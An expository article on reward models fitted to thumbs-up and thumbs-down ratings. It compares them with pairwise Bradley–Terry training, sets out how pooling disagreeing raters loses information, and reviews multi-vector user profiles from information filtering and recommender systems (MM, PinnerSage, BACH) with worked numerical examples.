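# One preference vector or several: reward models learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

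## Preference vectors, thumbs ratings and what it means to lose information

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses. Developers fit it to human judgements so that responses people like score high, then use the scores to train the language model or choose among its answers. Some of those judgements are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's replies. The usual reward model pools everyone's judgements into one scoring rule, which amounts to a single list of weights called a preference vector. The question is what that pooling loses when people disagree or when one person has several interests, and what a system would gain by keeping several vectors and revising them as feedback comes in.

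Pooling ratings into one preference vector loses information when different people, or one person's different interests, favor opposite values of the same features. Several vectors can keep that information. Whether they improve answers depends on how many ratings each person gives and whether the system records who gave them. Most of the evidence on this comes from pairwise comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses, rather than from thumbs ratings.

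The reward model enters late in training, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field. Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on good demonstrations, and then fit a reward model to human feedback. Reinforcement learning next adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Without the penalty, training would exploit the weak spots that any reward model has. A simpler use of the reward model is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses, scores them all and sends the user the top one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the feedback directly, though a reward is still implicit in the formula.

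### From a response to a probability of approval

The weights are multiplied by numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers. A language model already does this when it processes a prompt x and a response y. It produces a long list of numbers at every word or word fragment, and the list at the last position can serve as a summary of the whole text. This summary is the embedding, written φ(x, y). Liu and colleagues give typical lengths of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

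The preference vector w has one weight per entry of the embedding. Multiplying entry by entry and adding up gives the score:

$$w\cdot\varphi(x,y) = w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \dots + w_d\varphi_d$$

Real embedding entries rarely have a clear meaning, but suppose there were just two, technical depth and jokes, and w gave them weights of 2 and −1. A technical answer would then score 2 without jokes and 1 with them.

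Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build their theory on this linear form. They get φ by removing the last layer of a pretrained model, and hold it fixed. In practice, developers usually also train the layers that compute φ, so φ changes along with w. Linearity is then a much weaker restriction, because training can change the features until a weighted sum fits.

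A score can be any number, while a thumbs rating is a yes or a no. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) connects them by squeezing any number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma\big(w\cdot\varphi(x,y) + b\big)$$

The constant b represents rater leniency, the general tendency to press thumbs-up regardless of the response. A total of 0 means even odds of a thumbs-up, and each additional point multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7. With b at 0, the plain technical answer gets a thumbs-up with probability 0.88 and the joking one with probability 0.73.

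### The two training objectives

Training searches for the weights that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, or equivalently, that minimise the negative logarithm of their probability. The formula for that probability contains different terms for thumbs ratings and pairwise comparisons. The symbol s denotes the whole score, including b.

| | Thumbs ratings | Pairwise comparisons |
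|---|---|---|
| One record | a prompt, one response, up or down | a prompt, two responses, which one is better |
| Name of the objective | binary cross-entropy | Bradley–Terry likelihood |
| Modelled probability | σ(s) | σ(s of the chosen response − s of the rejected one) |
| Loss for one record | −log σ(s) after a thumbs-up, −log(1 − σ(s)) after a thumbs-down | −log σ(s chosen − s rejected) |
| Effect of adding the same number to every score | every predicted probability changes | none |

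The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, is the standard choice for comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that with a linear reward, fitting it is the same as logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings in each comparison.

In the toy case, the plain technical answer beats the joking one with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves this prediction at 0.73 but lowers the predicted chances of a thumbs-up to 0.27 and 0.12. The model now predicts that most people would reject both answers, though most people liked them, and no comparison between the two could reveal the error. The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding any function of the prompt alone leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. A reward model could therefore score every answer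 to one question at around −10 and every answer to another at around +10, and still fit the comparisons perfectly.

A thumbs rating adds a zero point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get one by letting annotators reject every response they are shown. When there is only one response, their model is exactly the thumbs model. The score becomes the log-odds of accepting the response over rejecting it, and its sign separates acceptable from unacceptable. They want a zero point because best-of-N sampling based on comparisons alone can return the least bad of a poor batch. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, and a version that could decline to answer cut such failures by 70%.

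The zero point is easily shifted, however. Rho and Lee also calculate how rebalancing the data moves it. Suppose users approve of 90% of responses and an engineer resamples the ratings to get equal numbers of ups and downs. Every score then drops by log 9, about 2.2, and the model predicts 50% approval for a response whose true approval rate is 90%. The same distortion occurs without resampling if annoyed users are nine times as likely to leave a rating as contented ones.

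A second difficulty is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tend to come from different prompts. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-ups come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-downs from coding prompts, so a classifier can predict many of the ratings by learning that coding is bad, which doesn't help it choose between two pieces of code. They reweight the thumbs-down records so that their mix of prompts matches that of the thumbs-up records. Pairwise data avoids the problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

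Even so, the two objectives are close relatives. Jung and colleagues prove that when the same prompts supply both kinds of response, the thumbs loss is always larger than the pairwise loss. For a chosen response with score a and a rejected one with score c, the thumbs loss is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{c}) = 1 + e^{c-a} + e^{-a} + e^{c}$$

and the pairwise loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. Pushing the thumbs loss down thus lowers a ceiling on the pairwise loss. The ceiling can be a high one. If the toy user rejects the joking answer (score 1) and approves the plain one (score 2), the pairwise loss is 0.31 and the thumbs loss is 1.44, because the ranking is right but the joking answer's score still predicts approval.

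How well thumbs-style training works in practice is a little less certain than the headline results suggest, because some of the training labels were derived from comparisons or scores rather than from users pressing a button. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained language models on a yes-or-no signal per response and matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. They argue that such signals are cheaper and more abundant than comparisons, which seems right. But they produced many of their labels by splitting comparisons, marking the winner as desirable and the loser as undesirable, though they report that the method's success doesn't depend on this. Jung and colleagues made part of their thumbs data from helpfulness scores, treating a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang,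 Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the scores in that dataset to a commercial language model.

Binary cross-entropy on single responses has been used for longer in mathematics and other checkable tasks than with thumbs ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its main title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes reward models for such tasks that predict whether an answer is correct. The loss is the same for thumbs ratings, but a correctness label can be checked against an answer key, while two people who rate the same reply differently may both be reporting their taste accurately.

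### One person's interests and several people's disagreements

"People have varied preferences" can mean that one person wants different things on different occasions, or that different people want different things from the same response.

Older work on information filtering, which sends people documents they are likely to want, studied the variety of one person's interests. Profiles at the time usually held one weighted vector per user. Someone who follows both football and gardening is badly served by a vector halfway between the two. In *Self-Adaptive User Profiles for Large-Scale Data Delivery*, Çetintemel, Franklin and Giles (2000) gave each user several vectors and let their number and position change with feedback.

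Most reward-model work on varied preferences deals with disagreement between people. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) observe that fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons amounts to inventing a single user with the population's average preferences. They propose giving each person their own weights on a shared set of features. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also criticizes pooling people's preferences. It tests its alternative on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and 720 participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models.

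A system serving one person with several interests needs information about which interest is relevant, and it can often get this from the prompt because φ depends on x as well as y. But if the system serves people who disagree, it needs information about who is asking, which φ(x, y) does not contain.

Reward models with several outputs fit neither case. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then combine the scores. If these systems combine the scores the same way for everyone, they still use a single scoring rule.

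### Three senses of losing information

Arguments about pooling often go past each other because "loses information" can mean three things. Call them representation loss, identification loss and decision loss.

**Representation loss** occurs when no single vector can reproduce the feedback. Suppose a user approves of answers that are either technical or funny, but rejects answers that are both or neither. Let w₁ be the weight for technical depth, w₂ the weight for jokes, and b a constant added to the score, with a positive score predicting approval. The two approvals require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two rejections require w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. Two vectors with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can reproduce the ratings if the model takes the higher of their two scores and b is −0.5.

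One vector can do it too if the embedding has a third entry for "technical and joking at once". An embedding with thousands of entries may well contain a similar one. Representation loss within one person therefore depends partly on the features. Disagreement between people is harder to represent. When one user approves a response and another rejects it, φ(x, y) is the same for both, so a larger embedding won't help unless the user becomes part of the input.

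Comparisons can also be impossible to fit with a single score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which models raters who attend to only some of what they compare, proves that a scalar reward of any form fits the comparisons exactly only if their log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. For example, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1 in log-odds, A must beat C by 2. This condition generally fails when raters' attention varies. Pooled thumbs ratings don't have this problem, because each response has its own approval rate p, which the score log(p/(1 − p)) reproduces. The cycle result therefore doesn't count against learning a single score from thumbs ratings.

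With **identification loss**, the feedback can't show which preference vectors produced it. Barreto and colleagues consider a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer the first of two responses and 49% prefer the second. With only one comparison per person, this population can't be distinguished from one in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the first response 51% of the time, however many people are asked. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes a less obvious case, in which raters who aren't paying attention may fall back on a default, such as a liking for short answers or familiar formats. Bradley–Terry can fit such a default perfectly, but the fitted reward then includes it, so short answers score higher than the same raters would judge them on reflection. Without further assumptions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and default explains the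 data equally well.

**Decision loss** is the reward lost by choosing a different response from the one that the true preferences would pick. Zhu and colleagues measure it as the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the learned model ranks first, averaged over prompts. Many errors cause no decision loss. Doubling w or shifting the zero point doesn't change which response ranks first, so the absolute level in thumbs ratings helps only when the system can decline or try again. But a good estimate of w can still lead to decision loss. For comparisons, Zhu and colleagues prove that the standard estimate converges on the true vector along the directions that the data cover, but they also construct cases where choosing by that estimate gives an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it is based on. This happens because rarely compared responses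 have noisy scores, so one that is overestimated by chance can rank first. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) therefore examines only whether the data identify the directions of the reward that would change a user's recommendation.

Barreto and colleagues use a game to measure decision loss in the 51/49 question. A player picks a response and scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers it. If the player chooses before seeing the user, the best possible average is 0.51 in both populations. If the player sees the user first, the best average rises to 1 where people hold firm and opposite views. It stays at 0.51 where everyone is nearly indifferent, so a separate vector for every user would gain nothing there.

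## Several vectors for one person: profiles that grow and shrink with feedback

A person with two strong, unrelated interests is a good candidate for several vectors. The clearest argument for this comes from 1990s work on information filtering systems. Users of those systems answered yes or no to one document at a time, so the older work is closer to thumbs ratings than most recent research on reward models is.

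### Rocchio feedback and the averaging fault

Filtering systems of the time turned each document into a vector with one entry per word. An entry was large if the word occurred often in that document and rarely in the rest of the collection. The system divided each vector by its length, so that long documents had no advantage, and compared two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when the documents share no words.

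The standard way to learn a user's profile was relevance feedback, in the form J. J. Rocchio published in 1971. It keeps a single vector q and adjusts it after each round of judgements. Çetintemel, Franklin and Giles (1999), in *Flexible User Profiles for Large Scale Data Delivery*, the technical report that preceded their paper of 2000, give the usual settings:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + 2\sum_{\text{approved}} v \;-\; 0.5\sum_{\text{rejected}} v$$

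Here v is the vector of a judged document, so an approval counts four times as much as a rejection.

Suppose a user follows football, at (1, 0), and gardening, at (0, 1). If the profile starts at zero, approving one page on each gives q = (2, 2), which points in the same direction as the average of the two interests. The cosine between q and either interest is 0.71. A page halfway between the two interests, perhaps on looking after football pitches, lies at (0.71, 0.71) and has a cosine of 1 with q, so it ranks above every page that is only about football or only about gardening.

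Rejecting the halfway page doesn't help. Each rejection subtracts 0.35 from both entries of q, which shortens the vector but leaves its direction and the ranking unchanged until the sixth rejection. Both entries then turn negative, and football pages and gardening pages rank below pages unrelated to either.

Changing Rocchio's settings can't fix this fault, because any linear score gives the point halfway between two documents the average of their scores, so it can never rank that point below both. Cosine similarity makes this worse, because the midpoint of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1, and scaling it to length 1 raises its score. A preference vector on fixed features has the same limitation.

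### How MM adds, moves and removes vectors

The alternative that Çetintemel and colleagues proposed, an algorithm called MM, keeps a set of vectors for each user. Every vector has a strength, which starts at 1 and measures how well the feedback supports it, and a temperature, which starts at 0 and tracks recent thumbs-downs. When the user rates a document v, MM takes these steps:

1. It finds the vector p with the highest cosine similarity to v.
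2. If the similarity is at least the threshold, 0.15 in most of the experiments, it moves p by the rule p ← (1 − η)p + ηfv. The step size η is 0.2, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
3. If the similarity is below the threshold, a thumbs-up creates a new vector at v. A thumbs-down has no effect.
4. After moving a vector, MM updates its strength and deletes it if the strength is below 1.
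5. If the vector survives, MM compares it with its nearest neighbor in the profile and merges the two if their similarity reaches the same threshold. The merged vector lies closer to the stronger of the two, and their strengths add up.

A new document's score is its similarity to the nearest vector. In the toy case, the first approval creates a vector at (1, 0). The second document has a cosine of 0 with that vector, so the second approval creates another at (0, 1). Pages on football and on gardening now score 1, and the halfway page scores 0.71, which is the order the user wants.

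MM can also learn from rejections here, which Rocchio's vector could not. If both vectors have gained some strength, a thumbs-down on the halfway page moves the football vector from (1, 0) to (0.66, −0.14). Its similarity to the halfway page drops from 0.71 to 0.54, but its similarity to football drops only from 1 to 0.98. A second thumbs-down does the same to the gardening vector.

The deletion rule depends on a vector's strength. As long as a vector receives only thumbs-ups, each one adds 1 to its strength. The first thumbs-down begins a period of uncertainty, in which successive thumbs-downs multiply the strength by e^(−c), e^(−2c), e^(−3c) and so on, with c = 0.5 in the experiments. Two in a row therefore multiply it by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. A vector of strength 5 falls to 3.03 and then to 1.12, and survives. A vector of strength 4 falls to 2.43 and then to 0.89, and MM removes it.

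After the two thumbs-downs, two thumbs-ups bring the first vector back to a strength of 5, a third ends the period of uncertainty, and only the fourth raises the strength to 6. If the user has lost interest but gives one stray thumbs-up in a run of thumbs-downs, the next thumbs-down cancels it. The rule is meant to respond quickly to changes of interest while tolerating some inconsistency, but it is harsh on new interests. A vector of strength 1 falls to 0.61 after a single thumbs-down nearby, and a vector needs a strength of 21 to survive three in a row.

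Merging keeps the profile small, but it can average separate interests into one vector again. Suppose the toy user, with two new vectors of strength 1, approves the halfway page twice. One vector moves close enough to the other for MM to combine them at (0.67, 0.44). The halfway page then ranks above the pages for both interests again, and the gardening page's score falls from 1 to 0.55, although the user gave no feedback suggesting a weaker interest in gardening.

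### The test on Yahoo pages

To test MM, Çetintemel and colleagues collected 900 web pages from Yahoo's directory, spread evenly over ten top-level categories with ten subcategories each. All the users were simulated. Each was interested in one, two or three top-level categories and gave a thumbs-up to every page in them and a thumbs-down to every other page. After 500 rated pages, they froze the profile and used it to rank 300 pages it had not been trained on.

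They measured average precision. For each relevant page, they calculated the share of pages ranked at or above it that were relevant, and then averaged these shares. If the three relevant pages in a collection rank second, fourth and sixth, the average precision is 0.5.

They compared MM with two versions of Rocchio feedback. The incremental version updates its one vector after every rating, as MM does. The grouped version collects a batch of ratings before each update, which makes the updates less noisy. The table shows the gains in precision over incremental Rocchio, and its last column is calculated from the others by division.

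| Simulated interests | Grouped Rocchio over incremental | MM over incremental | MM over grouped Rocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| Two | 27.4% | 58.7% | 25% |
| Three | 24.5% | 64.2% | 32% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the incremental version is a weak baseline. A Rocchio profile that processed all 500 ratings at once scored only 3 to 4 percentage points above the grouped one, and MM still beat it. MM's lead also widens with the number of interests, as expected from the averaging fault.

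MM is well ahead even when the user has only one interest, probably because a top-level Yahoo category covers ten subcategories, so one simulated interest was already a mixture of subjects. Consistent with this, in runs with two categories of interest, MM kept up to 66 vectors for a user who had approved roughly 120 pages. These vectors are better described as small groups of similar pages than as "interests" in the everyday sense.

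The threshold controls how finely MM groups the pages a user has approved. At 0, MM keeps a single vector and performs about as well as incremental Rocchio. At 1, it keeps a vector for every distinct approved page. Precision rose with the threshold up to about 0.15 and then began to level off, so MM gained most of the benefit long before it was storing every page separately. Very high thresholds also slow adaptation and risk fitting noise.

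In a harder test, the interests came from subcategories across the directory instead of whole categories. With 30% of the pages relevant, precision fell by 18.5% for grouped Rocchio and by 9.0% for MM, which needed only three or four more vectors.

Çetintemel and colleagues also changed the simulated interests after 200 pages, to test whether deleting vectors matters. When the user replaced one of two interests, MM recovered its earlier precision much faster with deletion than without it. When the user replaced both, MM without deletion stayed below grouped Rocchio for the rest of the run, because the old vectors kept recommending pages the user no longer wanted. With deletion, MM was ahead of grouped Rocchio about 200 pages after the change. If the user only added an interest, deletion made no difference. A profile with several vectors may therefore do worse than a single average when someone's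 interests change completely, unless it can drop old vectors.

### Silence and dislikes

A simulated user judges pages by category alone, whereas a real person might reject a gardening page because it is badly written or because they read the same advice yesterday. MM would count this against gardening, and if the interest was new, one such rejection would delete it. The problem is probably larger for a chatbot, where a user may give a thumbs-down because of a factual error, the answer's length or its tone, without having lost interest in the subject.

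The simulated user also rated every page. MM changes a vector's strength only when the user rates something close to it, so if a person loses interest in gardening and stops rating gardening pages, the gardening vector keeps its full strength indefinitely. The quick recoveries in the experiment depended on the user repeatedly giving a thumbs-down to pages on the abandoned subject.

Dislikes are a more basic problem because a thumbs-down can push away or delete an existing vector but never create one. Suppose someone dislikes clickbait on any subject. MM ignores a thumbs-down on clickbait that is far from all their current interests, and near those interests each vector has to learn the dislike separately. A single vector could record it once, as a negative weight that applies to every subject. Letting MM create vectors for dislikes wouldn't fix this without a different scoring rule, because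 the score is the similarity to the nearest vector and an additional vector can't lower it.

Keeping a separate vector for each interest works best when the interests have little in common, as with Yahoo categories. If a person has tastes that apply across subjects, that is a reason to share something between the vectors.

### One non-linear profile for several topics

The methods compared with MM in the experiment were all linear averages, so its success might show that linear profiles are too limited rather than that people need several profiles. Nikolaos Nanas took the view that linear profiles are too limited. His doctoral thesis, *Towards Nootropia* (2004), represents all of a user's topics in one network of words. As feedback arrives, the profile adjusts the weights of its words, adds new words and drops those that are no longer important.

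Nanas, Vavalis and De Roeck (2010), in *A Network-Based Model for High-Dimensional Information Filtering*, give a neat example of what a word vector can't express. A user is interested in "long river" and "bank holidays". A vector that contains these four words gives equal support to "river banks" and "long holidays", which the user never asked for. Their network links words that occur within ten words of each other in documents the user liked. For a text containing two profile words, k and n, where n has the higher weight, the score is

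$$w_k a_k + w_n a_n + (w_n - w_k)\,a_k\,\ell_{kn}$$

The w's are the weights of the words in the profile, the a's are their weights in the text, and ℓ is the strength of the link between two words. The first two terms are the ordinary linear score, and the third is a bonus for linked words. Suppose "long" and "bank" have weight 1, "river" and "holidays" have weight 2, and every a is 1. Links of strength 0.5 join "long" to "river" and "bank" to "holidays". The linear score is 3 for both "long river" and "river banks". The network scores "long river" at 3.5 and "river banks" at 3, because "river" and "bank" are not linked.

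Nanas and colleagues tested this on 21,578 news stories from Reuters, with simulated users who had between one and five topics. The network and the single vector contained the same weighted words, so any difference came from the links. The network's average gain in precision was 10% with one topic, 34% with two, 46% with three, 50% with four and 46% with five. With three topics, the vector stopped improving after about 400 words, while the network continued to benefit from more than 2,000.

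These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the test collection included the 50 stories per topic used for training. For the smallest topic, those were 50 of the 112 relevant stories. This overlap matters most on small topics, where Nanas and colleagues report the network's greatest advantage. They also compared the network only with a single vector, so the result doesn't show that one non-linear profile is as good as MM's set of vectors.

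Still, the reply is logically sound. MM's scoring rule, which takes the highest of several similarities, is a single non-linear function of the document, and a flexible enough single model could learn it. A defender of one deep reward model can make the same argument, since such a model isn't a linear average of its training data. But MM also lets engineers remove one interest from a profile without retraining the rest.

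### PinnerSage and the value of a mixed list

Recommender systems, which suggest products, videos or posts, have since used the idea on a large scale. *Multi-Interest Recommendation*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), traces multiple interests in e-commerce recommendation back to 2005 and counts 172 papers on the subject by March 2025, 53 of them from 2024. The subject gained attention with MIND, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) built for the shopping app of the Chinese company Alibaba and described in *Multi-Interest Network with Dynamic Routing for Recommendation at Tmall*.

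The design closest to MM is *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020), a system at Pinterest, where people save images called pins. The paper shows the averaging fault on real data. When the embeddings of three pins, one on painting, one on shoes and one on science fiction, were averaged, the concept closest to the result was "energy boosting breakfast".

PinnerSage clusters the pins a user saved or clicked in the last 90 days, without changing their embeddings. Each pin starts as its own cluster. The system repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger increases within-cluster variance the least, and stops when further merging would join pins that are too far apart. A light user might end up with 3 to 5 clusters and a heavy user with 75 to 100. Each cluster is represented by its medoid, the member with the smallest total squared distance to the others, so the representative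 is always a real pin and can't drift into an unrelated topic.

Each cluster also has an importance score, and actions count less toward it as they age. An interest therefore fades when the user neglects it, even without a thumbs-down, which solves MM's problem with silence. The system samples three medoids with probability proportional to their clusters' importance and recommends pins close to them. It recalculates the clusters every day, and during the day a lighter version processes the latest 20 actions.

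Pal and colleagues tested PinnerSage on live users against a single vector, a time-weighted average of each user's pins. Both groups saw the same number of recommendations. PinnerSage increased saves and clicks by 4% on the home page and by 20% for shopping recommendations, which are substantial gains for a working product. Unlike thumbs ratings, saves and clicks include no explicit dislikes.

In the offline retrieval test, each method picked up to 400 pins out of billions and was scored on how many of the user's next actions were close to one of those pins. In the offline ranking test, each method had to place the pins a user acted on above those the user had ignored. All figures are improvements over using only the latest pin as the user's vector.

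| Profile | Retrieval | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One vector: time-weighted average | 28% | 8% |
| One vector: sequence model | 31% | 21% |
| One vector: a single sampled PinnerSage medoid | 33% | 24% |
| Several vectors: PinnerSage with cluster averages | 105% | 37% |
| Several vectors: PinnerSage with medoids | 110% | 37% |

Averaging within a cluster does little harm, as the last two rows show, but averaging across clusters does more. Choosing only one cluster is only slightly better than averaging them all, with 33% against 28% in retrieval. Most of the benefit comes from offering a list that covers several interests, so that at least one item fits what the user wants next.

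A chatbot usually sends one answer, so it can't hedge in this way. A reward model's task is also more like ranking than retrieval, since it scores responses that already exist. PinnerSage beats the best single vector by about 58% in retrieval but only about 10% in ranking. On the other hand, a chatbot can use the prompt, while Pinterest has to guess what a person opening the home page wants.

Using several vectors also slows retrieval. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) describes a later Pinterest system that learns its vectors instead of clustering saved pins. Its 90th-percentile retrieval time rose from 150 to 205 milliseconds. The engineers also had to limit how many candidates came from a user's minor interests, because fetching too many made the recommendations worse.

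### Why learned vectors collapse

MM and PinnerSage derive the number of vectors from the user's history. MIND's successors mostly fix the number in advance and train a neural network to produce the vectors. One of the best known, ComiRec (*Controllable Multi-Interest Framework for Recommendation*, 2020), adds a setting that trades accuracy against the diversity of the recommendations.

Training such a network can leave most of a user's vectors unused or nearly identical to the dominant one. *BACH* (Nguyen, Albert and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the usual procedure, which updates only the vector nearest to the item the user chose. A vector that starts out slightly worse is nearest less often, so it receives fewer updates and falls further behind. *MIMA* (2026) calls the result interest collapse, in which the vectors retrieve largely the same items, and *GemiRec* (2025) reports relatively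 severe collapse in ComiRec. MM avoids idle vectors because it creates one only when a liked document fits none of the existing ones.

Nguyen and colleagues compared one-vector and several-vector models with the same loss and item representations. They used film ratings of 4 or higher from MovieLens-20M and a log of user behavior from the shopping site Taobao. The measure below is the share of a user's later choices that appear among the top 100 recommendations.

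| Model | Vectors per user | MovieLens-20M | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | several | 0.164 | 0.065 |
| ComiRec, better version | several | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Shared encoder, only the nearest vector updated | several | 0.308 | 0.113 |
| Shared encoder | one | 0.331 | 0.127 |
| SASRec, a sequence model | one | 0.338 | 0.126 |
| Shared encoder, every item scored by its own nearest vector | several | 0.341 | 0.137 |
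| BACH, better version | several | 0.350 | 0.142 |

MIND and ComiRec do worse than a single vector, but they also read the user's history with a different network, which Nguyen and colleagues consider weaker. The rows labelled "shared encoder" are more informative because these models read the history in the same way. With the usual training procedure, several vectors do worse than one. They do better when training scores every item by its own nearest vector, as the finished system will. BACH goes further and updates all the vectors on every example, each in proportion to how likely it is to account for the choice.

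Even then, the improvement over one vector is modest, at about 6% on MovieLens and 12% on Taobao. These figures come from Nguyen and colleagues, who designed BACH, and cover only users with at least 80 recorded interactions. Few chatbot users are likely to leave that many thumbs ratings.

Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for users with short histories. In *COMPOTE*, they used Amazon reviews and required only five interactions per user. Their network begins training by updating all its vectors equally and gradually shifts to updating only the best one, so that no vector falls behind before it can specialize. It outperformed both single-vector and earlier several-vector systems. When they held the network's size constant, the gain came from the training schedule rather than extra capacity. However, the network is trained on everyone's histories,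 so a user with five reviews benefits from patterns in other people's behavior. MM lacks this benefit because it learns each profile from one person's feedback alone.

Castres Saint Martin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more vectors can be worse. Suppose a user will choose one item with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.3. With four vectors, the best solution under their training objective gives each of these items its own vector. Both items then get the maximum score of 1, so the scores don't show which one the user is more likely to choose. BACH addresses a related weakness by learning how much each vector matters to each user. In one variant, all users share the same 128 or 256 vectors and differ only in these weights, so the system doesn't need to learn new vectors for a new user.

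## What one aggregate score learns when users disagree

A profile that averages one person's interests can fail to match any of them. When people who disagree rate the same responses, pooling their ratings instead averages how likely each person is to press thumbs-up.

### The approval rate as the learned target

Suppose the raters fall into groups. Group k supplies a share πₖ of the ratings and scores responses by its own rule rₖ, which includes its leniency. A randomly drawn rating of response y to prompt x is then a thumbs-up with probability

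$$p(x,y)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)\big)$$

A model that doesn't know who is rating has to predict a single probability q that a response gets a thumbs-up. If a share p of the response's ratings are thumbs-up, the model's average binary cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = p, so with enough ratings and a flexible enough model, training arrives at the approval rate p, and the learned score is log(p/(1 − p)). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent result for pairwise comparisons, where the pooled loss is lowest at the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share.

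Once a group is almost certain to approve a response, liking it even more barely raises the approval rate. If two groups of equal size score a response at 6 and −1, its average score is 2.5 but its approval rate is only 0.63. A response that both groups score at 1 has an approval rate of 0.73, so the model ranks it higher.

The shares πₖ are also measured in ratings rather than people, so someone who rates fifty responses a week has fifty times the influence of someone who rates one. If a group tends to rate only responses that annoy it, its share varies from response to response, and the learned score mixes people's tastes with how likely they are to rate.

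Groups with opposite tastes can cancel each other out. If two equal groups have the vectors w and −w, with no leniency term, the approval rate is 0.5 for every response because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, and the best single vector is zero. If 60% of the ratings come from the first group, the approval rate is 0.4 + 0.2σ(z), where z is that group's score. The best single vector then ranks responses exactly as the majority does, but it is only about a fifth as long as the majority's vector when scores are modest.

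If leniency adds 1 to both groups' scores in the equal case, a response that neither group likes or dislikes gets an approval rate of 0.73, while one that they score at +2 and −2 before leniency gets 0.61. A flexible model would then learn to prefer bland responses, even though neither group prefers them.

### Two groups and three responses

In a fuller example, group 1 supplies 60% of the ratings. It approves response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.2. Group 2 supplies the other 40% and approves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The pooled approval rates are

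$$p(A)=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58,\qquad p(B)=0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.9=0.48$$

The learned scores are 0.32 for A and −0.08 for B, so a system that serves the top-ranked response gives A to everyone and satisfies 58% of users. Serving each group its favorite would satisfy 90%, so the decision loss is 0.32. All of that loss falls on group 2, whose members' chance of getting an answer they approve of drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

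If we add a compromise, C, that both groups approve with probability 0.6, its overall approval rate is also 0.6, and the aggregate picks it over A. Compared with A, group 1's approval drops by 0.3 and group 2's rises by 0.5. But C wins only narrowly, and only while the groups are similar in size. A wins if group 1's share rises above 62.5%, and B wins if it falls below about 43%. The aggregate can therefore look like a fair compromise one month and majority rule the next because the mix of raters has changed, even if no one's preferences have.

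A system that could tell the groups apart would never serve C.

### Comparisons can pick a different winner

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a single reward model learns from pairwise comparisons made by people who disagree. It treats the rater's identity as hidden context, a term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, the learned reward ranks responses by their average win rate, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a random alternative. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places on each ballot.

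The average win rate and the approval rate can favor different responses even when the underlying tastes are the same. Suppose the two groups compare A, B and C according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the log-odds of their approval probabilities as scores. A then beats B in 59% of comparisons and C in 54%, while C beats B in 57%. A has the highest average win rate, but C has the highest approval rate. Group 1 likes A much more than C, which raises A's win rate, but it approves of both fairly often, so the difference has less effect on their approval rates.

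A starker case has only two responses, A and B. Suppose 60% of users approve both but slightly prefer A, while the other 40% approve only B. The approval rates are 60% for A and 100% for B, so thumbs ratings favor B. If users always choose the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so comparisons favor A. But if the majority often chose B by chance, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when two scores are close, B could win the comparisons too. If the minority always chooses B, A wins only when the majority chooses it more than five times in six.

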